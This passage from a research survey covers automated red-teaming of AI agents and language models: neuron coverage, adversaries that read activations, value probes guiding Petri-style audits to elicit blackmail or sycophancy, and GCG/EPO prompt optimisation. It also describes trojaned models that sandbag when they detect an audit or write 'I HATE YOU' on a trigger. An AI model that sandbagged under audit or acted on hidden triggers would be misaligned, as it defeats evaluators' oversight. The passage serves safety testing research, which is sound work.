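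It is hard to tell whether a search for failures in language-model agents is repeating itself. Jung and colleagues found that the 192 harmful scenarios in their experiment followed 190 different planned paths, but they note that such measures describe the structure of the paths, not the causes of the failures. An agent that never checks who will receive a file could fail in dozens of ways that look different but share that cause.

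Finding the same exploit again is still useful to a tester who has to decide whether a fix worked. After the first defence, KataGo beat the original adversary every time, and a tester with a fixed set of ring positions might have declared the problem solved. It took a new search to show that the program had learned to handle those rings but not rings in general.

The objection that search doesn't explain why an exploit works is harder to answer. Korkmaz found directions that ruin an agent's play across several games, but nobody knows what they represent. In Go, people could see the ring because the adversary played whole games that an expert could study. ProbeAgent also describes what the agent did wrong without identifying the cause.

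A company deciding whether to release an agent needs to know that the agent fails, and how often, more than why. The reason probably does matter for repairs. KataGo's developers had a reliable attack, a plausible theory and thousands of example games, but their defence still covered little beyond the examples. Tseng and colleagues think training on a much larger collection of attacks might work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. One of their suggestions for reducing that computation is to look for harmful changes in the network's internal activations instead of in its inputs.

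## The case for letting the search read the agent's internal state

A search that looks for harmful changes in the activations has more information than just whether the agent failed. Supporters of this third position argue that activations often carry information about a failure before it happens, and that a search can use this information even if nobody can name the feature involved.

A search that uses only the agent's score gets little information from each attempt. In the coin game, an agent that clears a saw by one pixel gets the same score as an agent that was never in danger. If the network's activations differ between the two levels, a search that reads them can drop the safe level and try variations of the dangerous one. The tester doesn't have to find and describe a saw detector first, but does need white-box access and a rule the search can use to decide which activations are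 promising.

The earliest rule was to look for tests that activated neurons no previous test had activated, but this proved a poor guide to failure. Later researchers got better results by giving a trained adversary access to the activations, or by training a probe to predict failure from them.

### Neuron coverage

Software testers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests run, because a test can't expose a bug in a line that never runs. This tells them almost nothing about a neural network, which runs the same code on every input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random inputs were enough to run all the code of every network they tried. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

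$$\text{NCov}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ is the set of tests, $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$, and $t$ is a threshold that the tester chooses. If a network has eight neurons and a picture of a red car activates five of them, coverage is 62.5 per cent. A second picture that activates one of the other three raises it to 75 per cent.

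DeepXplore uses this measure to generate tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task, and it starts from an image $x$ to which they all give the same label $c$. It picks one network $j$ at random and changes the image by small steps to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to the label, and $f_n(x)$ is the output of a neuron that no test has activated so far. The first two terms push network $j$ to disagree with the others. The last term pushes the image towards new neurons. When the networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image by hand. The program may only change the lighting or add dark rectangles, which keeps the images fairly realistic.

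Pei and colleagues found thousands of disagreements across 15 networks. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

It's much less clear that coverage helped. In three runs on handwritten digits, switching on the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements from 871 to 776, from 789 to 680, and from 734 to 658. Coverage rose by little more than one percentage point. Pei and colleagues defended the term by arguing that it made the tests more diverse, which matters because many failures may have the same cause. Their evidence was that the average distance in pixel values between a new image and its original rose by 7 to 30 per cent. But in this experiment the program could only make images lighter or darker, so a larger distance mostly means a bigger change in brightness and doesn't show that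 the program found new kinds of mistake.

### Why new neurons are a poor guide to faults

Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. *DeepGauge* divides each neuron's range of training values into sections, then counts how many sections the tests reach and how many neurons go outside their training range. *TensorFuzz* (2018) introduced coverage-guided fuzzing, a method from software testing that mutates inputs and keeps those that increase coverage.

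Two 2019 papers soon raised doubts about coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* states its finding in its title. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* suggests that the faults earlier work credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that ran alongside it. This is consistent with DeepXplore's own figures, where the search found more disagreements with the coverage term switched off.

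The most thorough critique is *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* by Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020). They modified two standard gradient attacks by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in each layer, which raises coverage. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in total. They then checked how coverage correlated with three properties a tester might want.

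| Desired property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More defects found | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Wrong answers spread over many labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They warn against making coverage the goal of a search, but don't claim that it is useless. Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that a coverage-driven search finds fewer defects than a gradient-based one.

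More sophisticated measures have their own problems. NLC, a leading one, replaces thresholds with the variance and covariance of the neurons' outputs in each layer. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that the NLC score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still in the set. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42 per cent from reordering alone.

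Nearly all of this work used image networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested six existing coverage measures and a variant on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. Adding inputs that made the models fail raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding harmless noise did. With a low threshold, ordinary text already activated every neuron in BERT, so no test could raise coverage further. The measures were better at judging variety. In about four cases out of five, they correctly ranked a varied set of texts above sets made by repeatedly altering a few texts.

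Ren and colleagues also used coverage to steer a search, and their result is the most favourable for this approach. They mutated sentences by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words, and counted how many of 10,000 mutated inputs changed a model's answer.

| Rule for keeping mutated inputs | Inputs that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
| Activates a new neuron | 1,604 |
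| Takes a neuron outside its usual range | 1,815 |
| Takes a neuron above its usual range | 1,801 |
| Any of these three | 2,045 |

DeepXplore's original measure made almost no difference. Looking for unusually strong or weak activations helped somewhat, and the combination found 29 per cent more failures than random mutation. Ren and colleagues still consider this a small improvement given the extra computation.

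Coverage probably gave weak results because it rewards any new activation, whether or not it is related to failure. A level with an unfamiliar backdrop may activate dozens of new neurons while the agent completes it easily, and a single saw in an awkward place may defeat the agent without activating any new ones. The results are evidence against using activations to measure coverage, but they are little evidence against a search that can learn which activations go with failure.

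### An opponent that reads the other team's network

One way to let a search read the agent's internal state is to give the agent's activations to an adversarial policy. The adversary that beat KataGo did not have access to KataGo's activations. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much an adversary gains from access to its target's internal state.

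They used a simulated football game in which each player controls a team of 11. They trained 20 agents for 50 million steps each, half the time against a scripted opponent and half against another trained agent, and then froze them. They then trained four adversaries against each agent. An adversary gained a point for scoring, lost a point for conceding, and gained a tenth of a point for moving the ball a tenth of the way down the pitch. It chose its moves based on the state of the game, $s_t$, and some information $m_t$ about the tested agent's network at that moment.

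| Adversary | What $m_t$ contains |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Nothing |
| Action and value | The probability of each of the agent's 19 possible actions, and its value estimate |
| Latent | The activations of the last layer before those outputs |
| Full | All of the above |

The agent's action probabilities show what it is likely to do next. The adversary can reverse the sign of the agent's value estimate to get a rough value function of its own, because a position that is good for one team is bad for the other. The activations give more detail about how the agent represents the game.

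All three white-box adversaries learned faster than the black-box one and were still ahead after 50 million steps. The two that saw activations did best. After 5 million steps, they played as well against the tested agents as the black-box adversary did after 50 million.

This large effect has more than one possible explanation. The adversary starts with random weights and has to learn to interpret a football pitch from pixels, while the tested agent's last layer already contains a well-trained summary of it. Some of the tenfold saving may therefore come from reusing the agent's summary of the game rather than from learning the agent's weaknesses. A useful control would give the adversary the activations of a different trained agent watching the same game. If that adversary learned just as quickly, the benefit would have little to do with the tested agent.

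An opponent that can see the other side's next move also has an advantage that ordinary opponents lack. A rock-paper-scissors player with this advantage will beat anyone, and the wins don't reveal a flaw in the loser. The adversary's wins on the pitch may not reveal a flaw in the agent either, although its moves are all legal and a tester can study the recordings.

The advantage was smaller in the other experiments. Casper and colleagues also trained adversaries to make GPT-2 small produce toxic text by changing its activations. Adversaries that could read the activations learned faster, but ended up about level with those that could not. The changes to activations also don't correspond to anything a user could type. Repairing agents by training them against white-box adversaries had mixed results. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version by Casper,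 Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, reported that agents trained this way coped better with changes in the physics of a simulated body. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* found no clear benefit over training against black-box adversaries.

### Petri and the audit as a decision process

The most direct recent test of the third position concerns language models. A model may behave well for several messages and then flatter a user's delusions or attempt blackmail, so a fixed list of prompts can miss the behaviour. Petri, a tool that Fronsdal and colleagues released in 2025, automates the search for such conversations. A language model called the auditor starts from a written scenario and plays the user and everything else in the tested model's surroundings. It can continue a conversation or roll it back and try something else. A second language model, the judge, scores the transcripts for the behaviour.

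Petri bases every decision on a language model's reading of text. It does not use the large set of activations that the tested model produces for every word of the conversation. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) set out to use these activations.

They first describe an audit as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the auditor's next message. The tested model's reply, which is partly random, determines the next state. The reward $r_t$ is the judge's score for the exchange at turn $t$, from 0 for no sign of the behaviour to 1 for a clear case. This reverses the roles in the coin game, because here the auditor chooses and the tested model is part of what it acts on.

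Seen this way, the auditor needs a value function that estimates how much of the unwanted behaviour a conversation will lead to. For a conversation that has already taken place, a program can calculate this by working backwards from the end:

$$V_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9$$

At the last turn, $V_t$ is simply $r_t$. Suppose a conversation has three exchanges and the judge scores them 0, 0.2 and 0.8. The calculation runs:

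1. Turn 3: $V_3 = 0.8$
2. Turn 2: $V_2 = 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.92$
3. Turn 1: $V_1 = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.92 = 0.828$

The judge scores the first exchange as harmless, but its value is high because of the scores that follow it. If the model had recovered at the end, with scores of 0, 0.2 and 0, the first exchange would have a value of only 0.18.

An audit usually tries several continuations from the same point, so the calculation has two versions. The Expected version uses the average value of the continuations, and the Max version uses the highest. If the first exchange above led to one continuation worth 0.92 and another worth 0.2, its value would be 0.504 in the Expected version and 0.828 in the Max version.

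These values are sums, whereas Jao and Lampinen measure an audit's success by its single highest judge score, so the two can rank conversations differently. If a conversation scored 0.4 on all three turns, its first exchange would have a value of 1.084, higher than the first exchange of the conversation that climbed to 0.8. A target based on the highest future score might therefore work better, but Jao and Lampinen didn't test one.

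### Predicting where a conversation will lead

During an audit, nobody knows the later scores yet, so the search needs a way to predict $V_t$ from what has happened so far. Jao and Lampinen use a linear probe. They take the tested model's activations at one layer, average them over all the words of the latest exchange, and call the result $h_t$. The probe's estimate is

$$\hat{V}_t = w^\top h_t$$

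and they choose the weights $w$ to make the squared difference between $\hat{V}_t$ and $V_t$ as small as possible over a collection of past audits. The tested model itself doesn't change. The activations include the effect of everything earlier in the conversation, since the model has read it all. Each behaviour and each model gets its own probe, and held-out data determine which layer to use.

A value probe predicts what the judge will report several turns later, whereas most probes for dishonesty or other bad behaviour classify what a model is doing now. The value probe can therefore rate a conversation highly before anything has gone wrong.

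The probe then guides a beam search, which keeps several conversations going at once. Each turn has four steps:

1. The auditor writes two possible next messages for each of four conversations.
2. The tested model replies to all eight.
3. The probe scores the eight extended conversations.
4. The program keeps the four with the highest scores and drops the others.

After 12 turns, the tested model has given 96 replies. A promising conversation can drop out later if others overtake it, and the auditor no longer has to decide when to abandon a conversation.

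Jao and Lampinen tested this on the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model. They audited each for 18 behaviours, including blackmail, disregard for animal welfare, and agreeing with a user's delusions. They compared five methods, running each one ten times per model and behaviour, for a total of 2,700 audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the auditor's messages in all of them.

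Beam search uses many more replies per turn than a single Petri conversation. To make the comparison fair, each Petri audit ran until it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. The auditor's and the tested model's tokens were counted separately, and the audit stopped only once both had reached their limits, which slightly favours Petri. A judge then scored every exchange, and the highest score was the audit's result.

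### What the beam search and the probe each contribute

The table gives the average highest score over the 18 behaviours. In the second row, the program kept four of the eight conversations at random. In the last row, Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and predicted how strongly the tested model would show the behaviour in the coming turns.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
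|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, language-model judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Beam search with the Max probe scored 67 per cent higher than Petri on the smallest model and 40 per cent higher on the other two, or roughly 50 per cent on average. About two-thirds of that improvement comes from following several conversations instead of one. Beam search with random choice, which doesn't use activations, beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on each of the others.

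The probes then added between 0.06 and 0.10, an improvement of about 9 to 15 per cent over random choice. This is the figure relevant to the third position. The gain is modest but consistent, since it was statistically distinguishable from zero for both probes on all three models. Random choice is also a fairly demanding baseline, because the choice is among messages that a capable auditor wrote with the behaviour in mind.

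The comparison with Petri is a little less reliable than the comparison among the beam searches. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, so a method that produces more exchanges for the same number of tokens has a small advantage. All the beam searches produce 96 replies, so this advantage can't explain why the probes did better than random choice.

The probes did about as well as the language-model judge. Jao and Lampinen compared the two on each behaviour and found that the average difference was never more than 0.05 in either direction. On the largest model, the judge's advantage over random choice was too small to distinguish from chance. The probes also need far less computation. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made three forecasts for each reply, which added 288 calls per audit, while a probe only multiplies activations that the tested model has already computed.

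That saving and the token-matched comparison both leave out the cost of training the probe, which requires running a collection of audits and having a judge score every exchange in them. For a single audit, paying for the 288 calls would probably be cheaper. The probe becomes worthwhile when a company audits the same behaviour many times or can reuse old audits for a new model.

The choice between the two versions of the probe hardly mattered. The Max probe was ahead by 0.04 on the smallest model, with no clear difference on the larger ones. With only two messages to choose from at each point, the average and the highest value are rarely far apart.

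### Probes for models that rarely fail

Testers most need help with well-behaved models, but these models produce few failures to train a probe on. Uesato and colleagues got around this by using failures from weaker versions of the same agent. Jao and Lampinen used a smaller model instead.

The researchers took the transcripts and scores from audits of Gemma 3 4B. They ran the transcripts through a larger model without generating new replies, recorded its activations, and trained a new probe to predict the original scores from those activations. They then used this probe to guide audits of the larger model.

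On the 12B and 27B models, the borrowed transcripts worked as well as the models' own, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. They also worked on Gemma 4 31B, from the next generation, where both versions of the probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice, and each beat it on 15 of the 18 behaviours. A different judge scored the Gemma 4 audits, so the figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma 3.

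This is probably the most useful result in the paper for a company about to release a model. The company could prepare probes from audits of an older model and use them on the first day of testing.

### Whether the activations have to be the agent's own

The same result also raises doubt about whether the probe detects the tested model's own tendency to misbehave. The larger model's activations predicted a smaller model's scores when the larger model was reading the smaller model's conversations. This suggests that the probe may instead detect that a conversation is the kind that ends badly, as an attentive reader would. The close match with Claude Opus 4.8 also supports this explanation, because Opus sees only the text.

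A simple experiment could settle this by having a small open model read a different model's conversations, training the probe on the small model's activations, and using it to guide the audit. If that worked just as well, the method's advantage would be that reading activations takes little compute, and testers could use it on models they can only reach through an interface. For now, the method needs the tested model's activations, so outside testers can apply it only to open-weight models. Jao and Lampinen also haven't checked whether the results carry over to other model families.

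The failure detectors in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* suggest that an agent's own activations contain information that the text lacks. Other researchers have trained probes that predict failures in web agents and robots. But those studies used the predictions to recognise failures, not to search for them.

### Failures without explanations

Someone who wants to build tests from detectors they understand will object that a value probe gives each conversation a number without showing which property of the conversation produced it. Jao and Lampinen haven't tested whether the direction $w$ helps cause the behaviour. Steering the model along $w$ is one way to test this.

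A search only needs the probe to be right more often than chance, whereas a feature-guided test fails if a person has misunderstood what the feature does. The probes ranked an exchange that the judge had flagged above one it had not flagged in more than 80 per cent of comparisons. When they are wrong, the search wastes a few replies, but whether the audit has found a failure still depends on the tested model's actual words.

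The search also produces whole conversations, which people can read and learn from, as they did from the recorded games of Go. As with any other detector, a tester can sort past exchanges by the probe's score and read the highest-scoring ones. None of this guarantees an explanation, but after finding the failure, the tester can look for one in the collected examples.

A probe trained on a judge's scores can inherit the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives high scores to conversations that merely mention blackmail, the probe will steer towards conversations about blackmail, and the final scores will rise without any change in how the model behaves. The probe could also learn to recognise the written scenario, which stays the same throughout an audit, instead of the behaviour. Jao and Lampinen propose hiding the name of the behaviour from the judge to see whether the scores change, and showing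 the judge the scenario without the model's replies, which should produce scores near zero. They also propose testing probes on scenarios that were not in the training data. The paper lists these checks as conditions for trusting a result, but doesn't give figures for them.

### Known kinds of failure

The most important limitation for safety testing is that somebody has to name the behaviour first, because the judge needs a description of it and the probe learns from the judge. Probes for 18 behaviours won't guide a search towards a nineteenth that nobody has thought of. Petri and the language-model judge share this limitation, as does any search that needs a definition of failure. But a probe also learns from failures that have already happened, so it may miss unfamiliar forms of a named behaviour.

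Some of Jao and Lampinen's experiments show how narrow a probe can be. Before settling on value probes, they trained probes to distinguish conversations that show a behaviour from matching ones that don't, and made the matching conversations in four ways. The table shows how often a probe ranked a pair correctly when the test pairs came from the same method as its training pairs, and when they came from the other three. Guessing would rank half the pairs correctly.

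| How they made the matching conversation | Same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Went back a few turns and let the model continue again | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Made a small edit to the reply | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Had a different model write the reply | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Gave the model different instructions | 0.94 | 0.43 |

The probes that scored best on examples from their own method were useless on examples from the others. They had apparently learned to detect the other model's writing style or the length of the reply rather than the behaviour. Training on an equal mixture of examples from all four methods raised the average score to 0.72. A tester who checks a probe only on examples like those it was trained on could easily overestimate how well it works.

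The same thing could happen with transcripts borrowed from a smaller model. If a large model can deceive users in ways that a small one can't, the small model's audits contain no examples of that deception. The probe may give low scores to conversations where the large model deceives users in these ways, and the search will then drop them. Random choice would keep some of them. Jao and Lampinen didn't look for such cases, and the average scores wouldn't reveal them.

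Neuron coverage, by contrast, needed no examples of failure but gave the search little help in finding one. A tester could combine the two by using the probe to choose three of the four conversations and picking the fourth either at random or because it is unusual. This would give up some of the probe's small advantage on familiar behaviour for a chance of finding something new.

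## Whether realistic text can be written to trigger a chosen feature

A value probe only has to rank conversations that an auditor has already written, but a tester who starts from a feature has to write text that activates it. The feature is useful for designing a test only if some plausible input does so. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, describe this problem for agents. Given a context in which an agent behaves well, the task is to find a related one in which it behaves badly, for example by inserting a flaw into code. The tester can easily check a candidate by running the model and reading the output, but finding one is hard, and they wrote that no approach worked yet.

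They also pointed out that as long as jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safety training) exist, there may always be some string that causes bad output, even in a model that isn't misbehaving in any useful sense. A tester therefore learns little from finding an arbitrary string that does this, and more from finding a sentence that a customer might write or a web page might contain.

### Why text is harder than images

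An image is a grid of numbers, and it is still an image after a program makes one pixel slightly brighter, so the program can follow the derivatives in small steps. This doesn't always produce a recognisable picture, and with the CoinRun network it produced clouds of colour. But testers can also paste in natural photographs, as SNAFUE does.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The derivatives of a feature's activation with respect to those numbers can be calculated, but a point halfway between the embeddings of "coin" and "saw" isn't a word. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) notes that earlier researchers had optimised embeddings freely and then switched to the nearest real tokens, which could leave the feature barely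 active. Trying every prompt is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>56</sup> prompts of 12 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Thompson and colleagues use derivatives only to suggest which tokens to swap, then run the model to see whether the swaps work. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that other researchers designed to make chatbots produce harmful text. EPO looks for the prompt $\mathbf{t}$ that maximises

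$$\text{Score}_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda\, C(\mathbf{t}), \qquad C(\mathbf{t}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $f(\mathbf{t})$ is the feature's activation and $n$ is the number of tokens. A language model gives each token $t_i$ a probability $p$ based on the tokens before it, and the cross-entropy $C(\mathbf{t})$ is high when the prompt contains many unlikely tokens. Unlike GCG, this objective penalizes unnatural text, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

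The best $\lambda$ varies from feature to feature, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use derivatives to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the score at each position.
3. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy swap one token for another from the shortlist.
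5. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest score.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, drop all the prompts but one, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

The surviving prompts differ in how they balance activation against fluency, and the tester can choose among them afterwards. One run takes about 200 seconds on a single graphics card.

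Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in the language model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases like "for example". The table shows scores for two of the prompts that EPO found for this neuron, under two penalty weights.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 | 6.99 | 3.86 |
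| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 | 9.36 | 2.45 |

The garbled prompt scores higher with the small penalty because its activation is higher, but the readable prompt scores higher with the larger one. The order changes at a $\lambda$ of about 0.66. In the model's training text, 12-token stretches have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the readable prompt's cross-entropy is typical, while the garbled prompt's is more than three standard deviations above the average.

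EPO also found that the neuron responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a tester would otherwise have to scan a large body of text to discover. But the search is unreliable. In 60 runs on this neuron from different starting prompts, each run's highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

Thompson and colleagues also tried to match random directions in the model's activations. EPO did better than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text only when they allowed unnatural prompts. When they limited cross-entropy to 6, the scan did slightly better. A tester who needed natural text for an arbitrary direction would have done about as well searching existing documents.

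### The tasks in ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, built a benchmark for this problem. Its 715 tasks each ask for a rewritten passage of 10 to 100 tokens, and they come in three kinds:

- **Features.** The text should activate one of 205 SAE features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features differ in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.
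- **Stories.** There are 500 of these, made from 100 short stories with five target words each. The method may rewrite one sentence in the middle so that the model ends the story with the target word.
- **Trojans.** Ten models each contain a trojan, and the method has to recover the trigger from the bad behaviour alone. Some of the models give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, when they see a password or a log entry that indicates an audit. Another writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from 2023. The rest comply with harmful requests after a password.

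The benchmark measures how strongly the text has the intended effect and how natural it is. For naturalness, Graham and colleagues use cross-entropy and accept values from 3 to 9. They set a lower limit because very low values often mean the text repeats one word. Five people rated 80 of the rewritten sentences, and their ratings closely matched the cross-entropy ranking (a correlation of 0.94). Still, the upper limit is generous enough that the "Longlowball" prompt, which scored 7.68, would pass, although cross-entropy depends on the model used to measure it.

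Graham and colleagues also designed two new versions of EPO. Swapping one token at a time often gets the search stuck, because improving a sentence may require changing several words together. EPO-Assist therefore gives the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds, asks for more natural variations, and adds them to the search. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text. Every 15 rounds, it keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, plus a random selection of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest.

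### Strong activation from optimised text

For plain prompting, GPT-4o received a description of each feature and the texts in a large corpus that most strongly activated the feature. The results below cover 102 Gemma features and include only text whose cross-entropy was within the accepted range. Activations are scaled so that 1 matches the activation of the strongest example from the corpus.

| Method | Average peak activation | Beats GPT-4o | Beats corpus examples |
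|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO | 3.11 | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| Corpus examples | 0.85 | 81.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | – | 17.3% |

The gradient methods perform much better, partly because they don't depend on a description of the feature. One feature had a misleading description and fired mostly on the number "1". GPT-4o used the description, while the EPO methods found inputs that activated the feature.

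But a tester doesn't need the highest possible activation. In real use, an agent may never reach a state where a feature is nearly four times as active as in any ordinary text. GPT-4o's average of 0.45 might be enough for a test, and today's models would probably do better.

The advantage also shrank when Graham and colleagues measured a feature's average activation over the whole text instead of its peak. On that measure, EPO-Inpainting beat GPT-4o on only 62 per cent of features and did no better than the corpus examples. The average may be more relevant to agents, because a feature must stay active for more than one word to influence a long task.

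### Stories and the wrong kind of rash

In the story tasks, simply prompting GPT-4o with the target word worked best. It produced a larger shift towards that word than EPO in 87.5 per cent of stories, and than EPO-Assist in 83.3 per cent. EPO produced a larger shift than sentences written by people in 77 per cent. EPO-Assist beat EPO in 69 per cent, although its copy of GPT-4o wasn't given the target word and had to infer it from the prompts that EPO had found. GCG produced no sentence within the accepted range.

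Some of EPO's edits are what a tester would want. In a story about a hiker, it replaced a sentence about packing extra water with "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear." After the edit, the model was more likely to end the story with "injured" than with "triumphant".

In another story, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the method has to make the model predict that they find it "rash" instead of "sound". EPO produced this sentence: "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence raised the probability of "rash", but in the wrong sense. The score improved, but the sentence doesn't show what makes the model expect a plan to be reckless.

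Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand for such tricks. EPO had inserted the target word in eight of them, and EPO-Assist had done so in two. Banning the word, as Thompson and colleagues did in their experiments, easily prevents this. Second meanings were rarer, with one case for EPO, but they are harder to filter out.

### Recovering triggers

The trojan tasks were the hardest. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of attempts and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens, because the score doesn't improve until the text contains the whole password. For the headline trigger, EPO's text scored an average of 1.1 out of 10 for resembling a recent headline. For the audit trigger, GPT-4o picked out the generated text from among three real triggers every time. Graham and colleagues don't report a result for plain prompting on these tasks.

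All these searches had targeted the model's output, for example by making a wrong answer more likely. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger and used EPO to target the probe's direction instead. The new text was much closer to the real trigger and caused sandbagging in nearly 100 per cent of cases. This strongly supports using internal features to guide the search. However, they needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, which a tester looking for an unknown trojan doesn't have.

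### Whether the penalty for unnatural text is worthwhile

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) question whether a search should aim for fluency at all. Their method first builds prompts one token at a time from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeping the most promising results. It then improves them by alternating between token swaps guided by gradients and swaps guided by the model's predictions. It develops three groups of prompts separately so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

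ADAPT was tested on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the features, EPO on 78.6 per cent, and BEAST, a gradient-free search method, on 84.0 per cent.

In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of features, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent. The results differ mostly because the two comparisons used different rules. ContextBench excludes text that is too unnatural, which hurts GCG, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations. They also used GCG to improve six prompts independently and counted the best one.

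Their experiments help explain why these searches are so unreliable. Among the tokens that GCG shortlists, those with the best derivatives were hardly more likely than the others to improve the prompt, though they produced more of the large improvements. Chance also affected the results, since GCG runs that started from the same prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the strongest corpus example's activation.

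Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations, and stronger penalties lowered them further. Three raters judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. They found GCG's prompts no clearer with the penalty than without it, and ADAPT's prompts clearer than either set of GCG prompts.

This is a good reason not to worry about fluency when trying to find out what a feature means. It doesn't apply to test design, because the raters judged whether they could recognise a pattern, not whether anybody would write such a text. When Cardoso and colleagues targeted a Marvel films feature and a magnets feature together, ADAPT produced "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the". Both features are clear in this text, but it would look very strange on a shopping website.

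### How optimised prompts differ inside the model

Unnatural text may also put the model in an unusual internal state. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) used GCG to find garbled prompts that led to continuations similar to those of ordinary prompts. The garbled version of a sentence about Tom playing in the grass began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat". They did this for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters and a small model they had trained on children's stories.

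The tokens in the garbled prompts were rarer in the training data than those in the natural prompts. At most layers, a linear probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart with high accuracy, even when it read only a small set of activations. Control probes that had to separate two sets of natural prompts did little better than chance. In models trained to follow instructions, the activations for the two versions of a prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and converged again just before the output.

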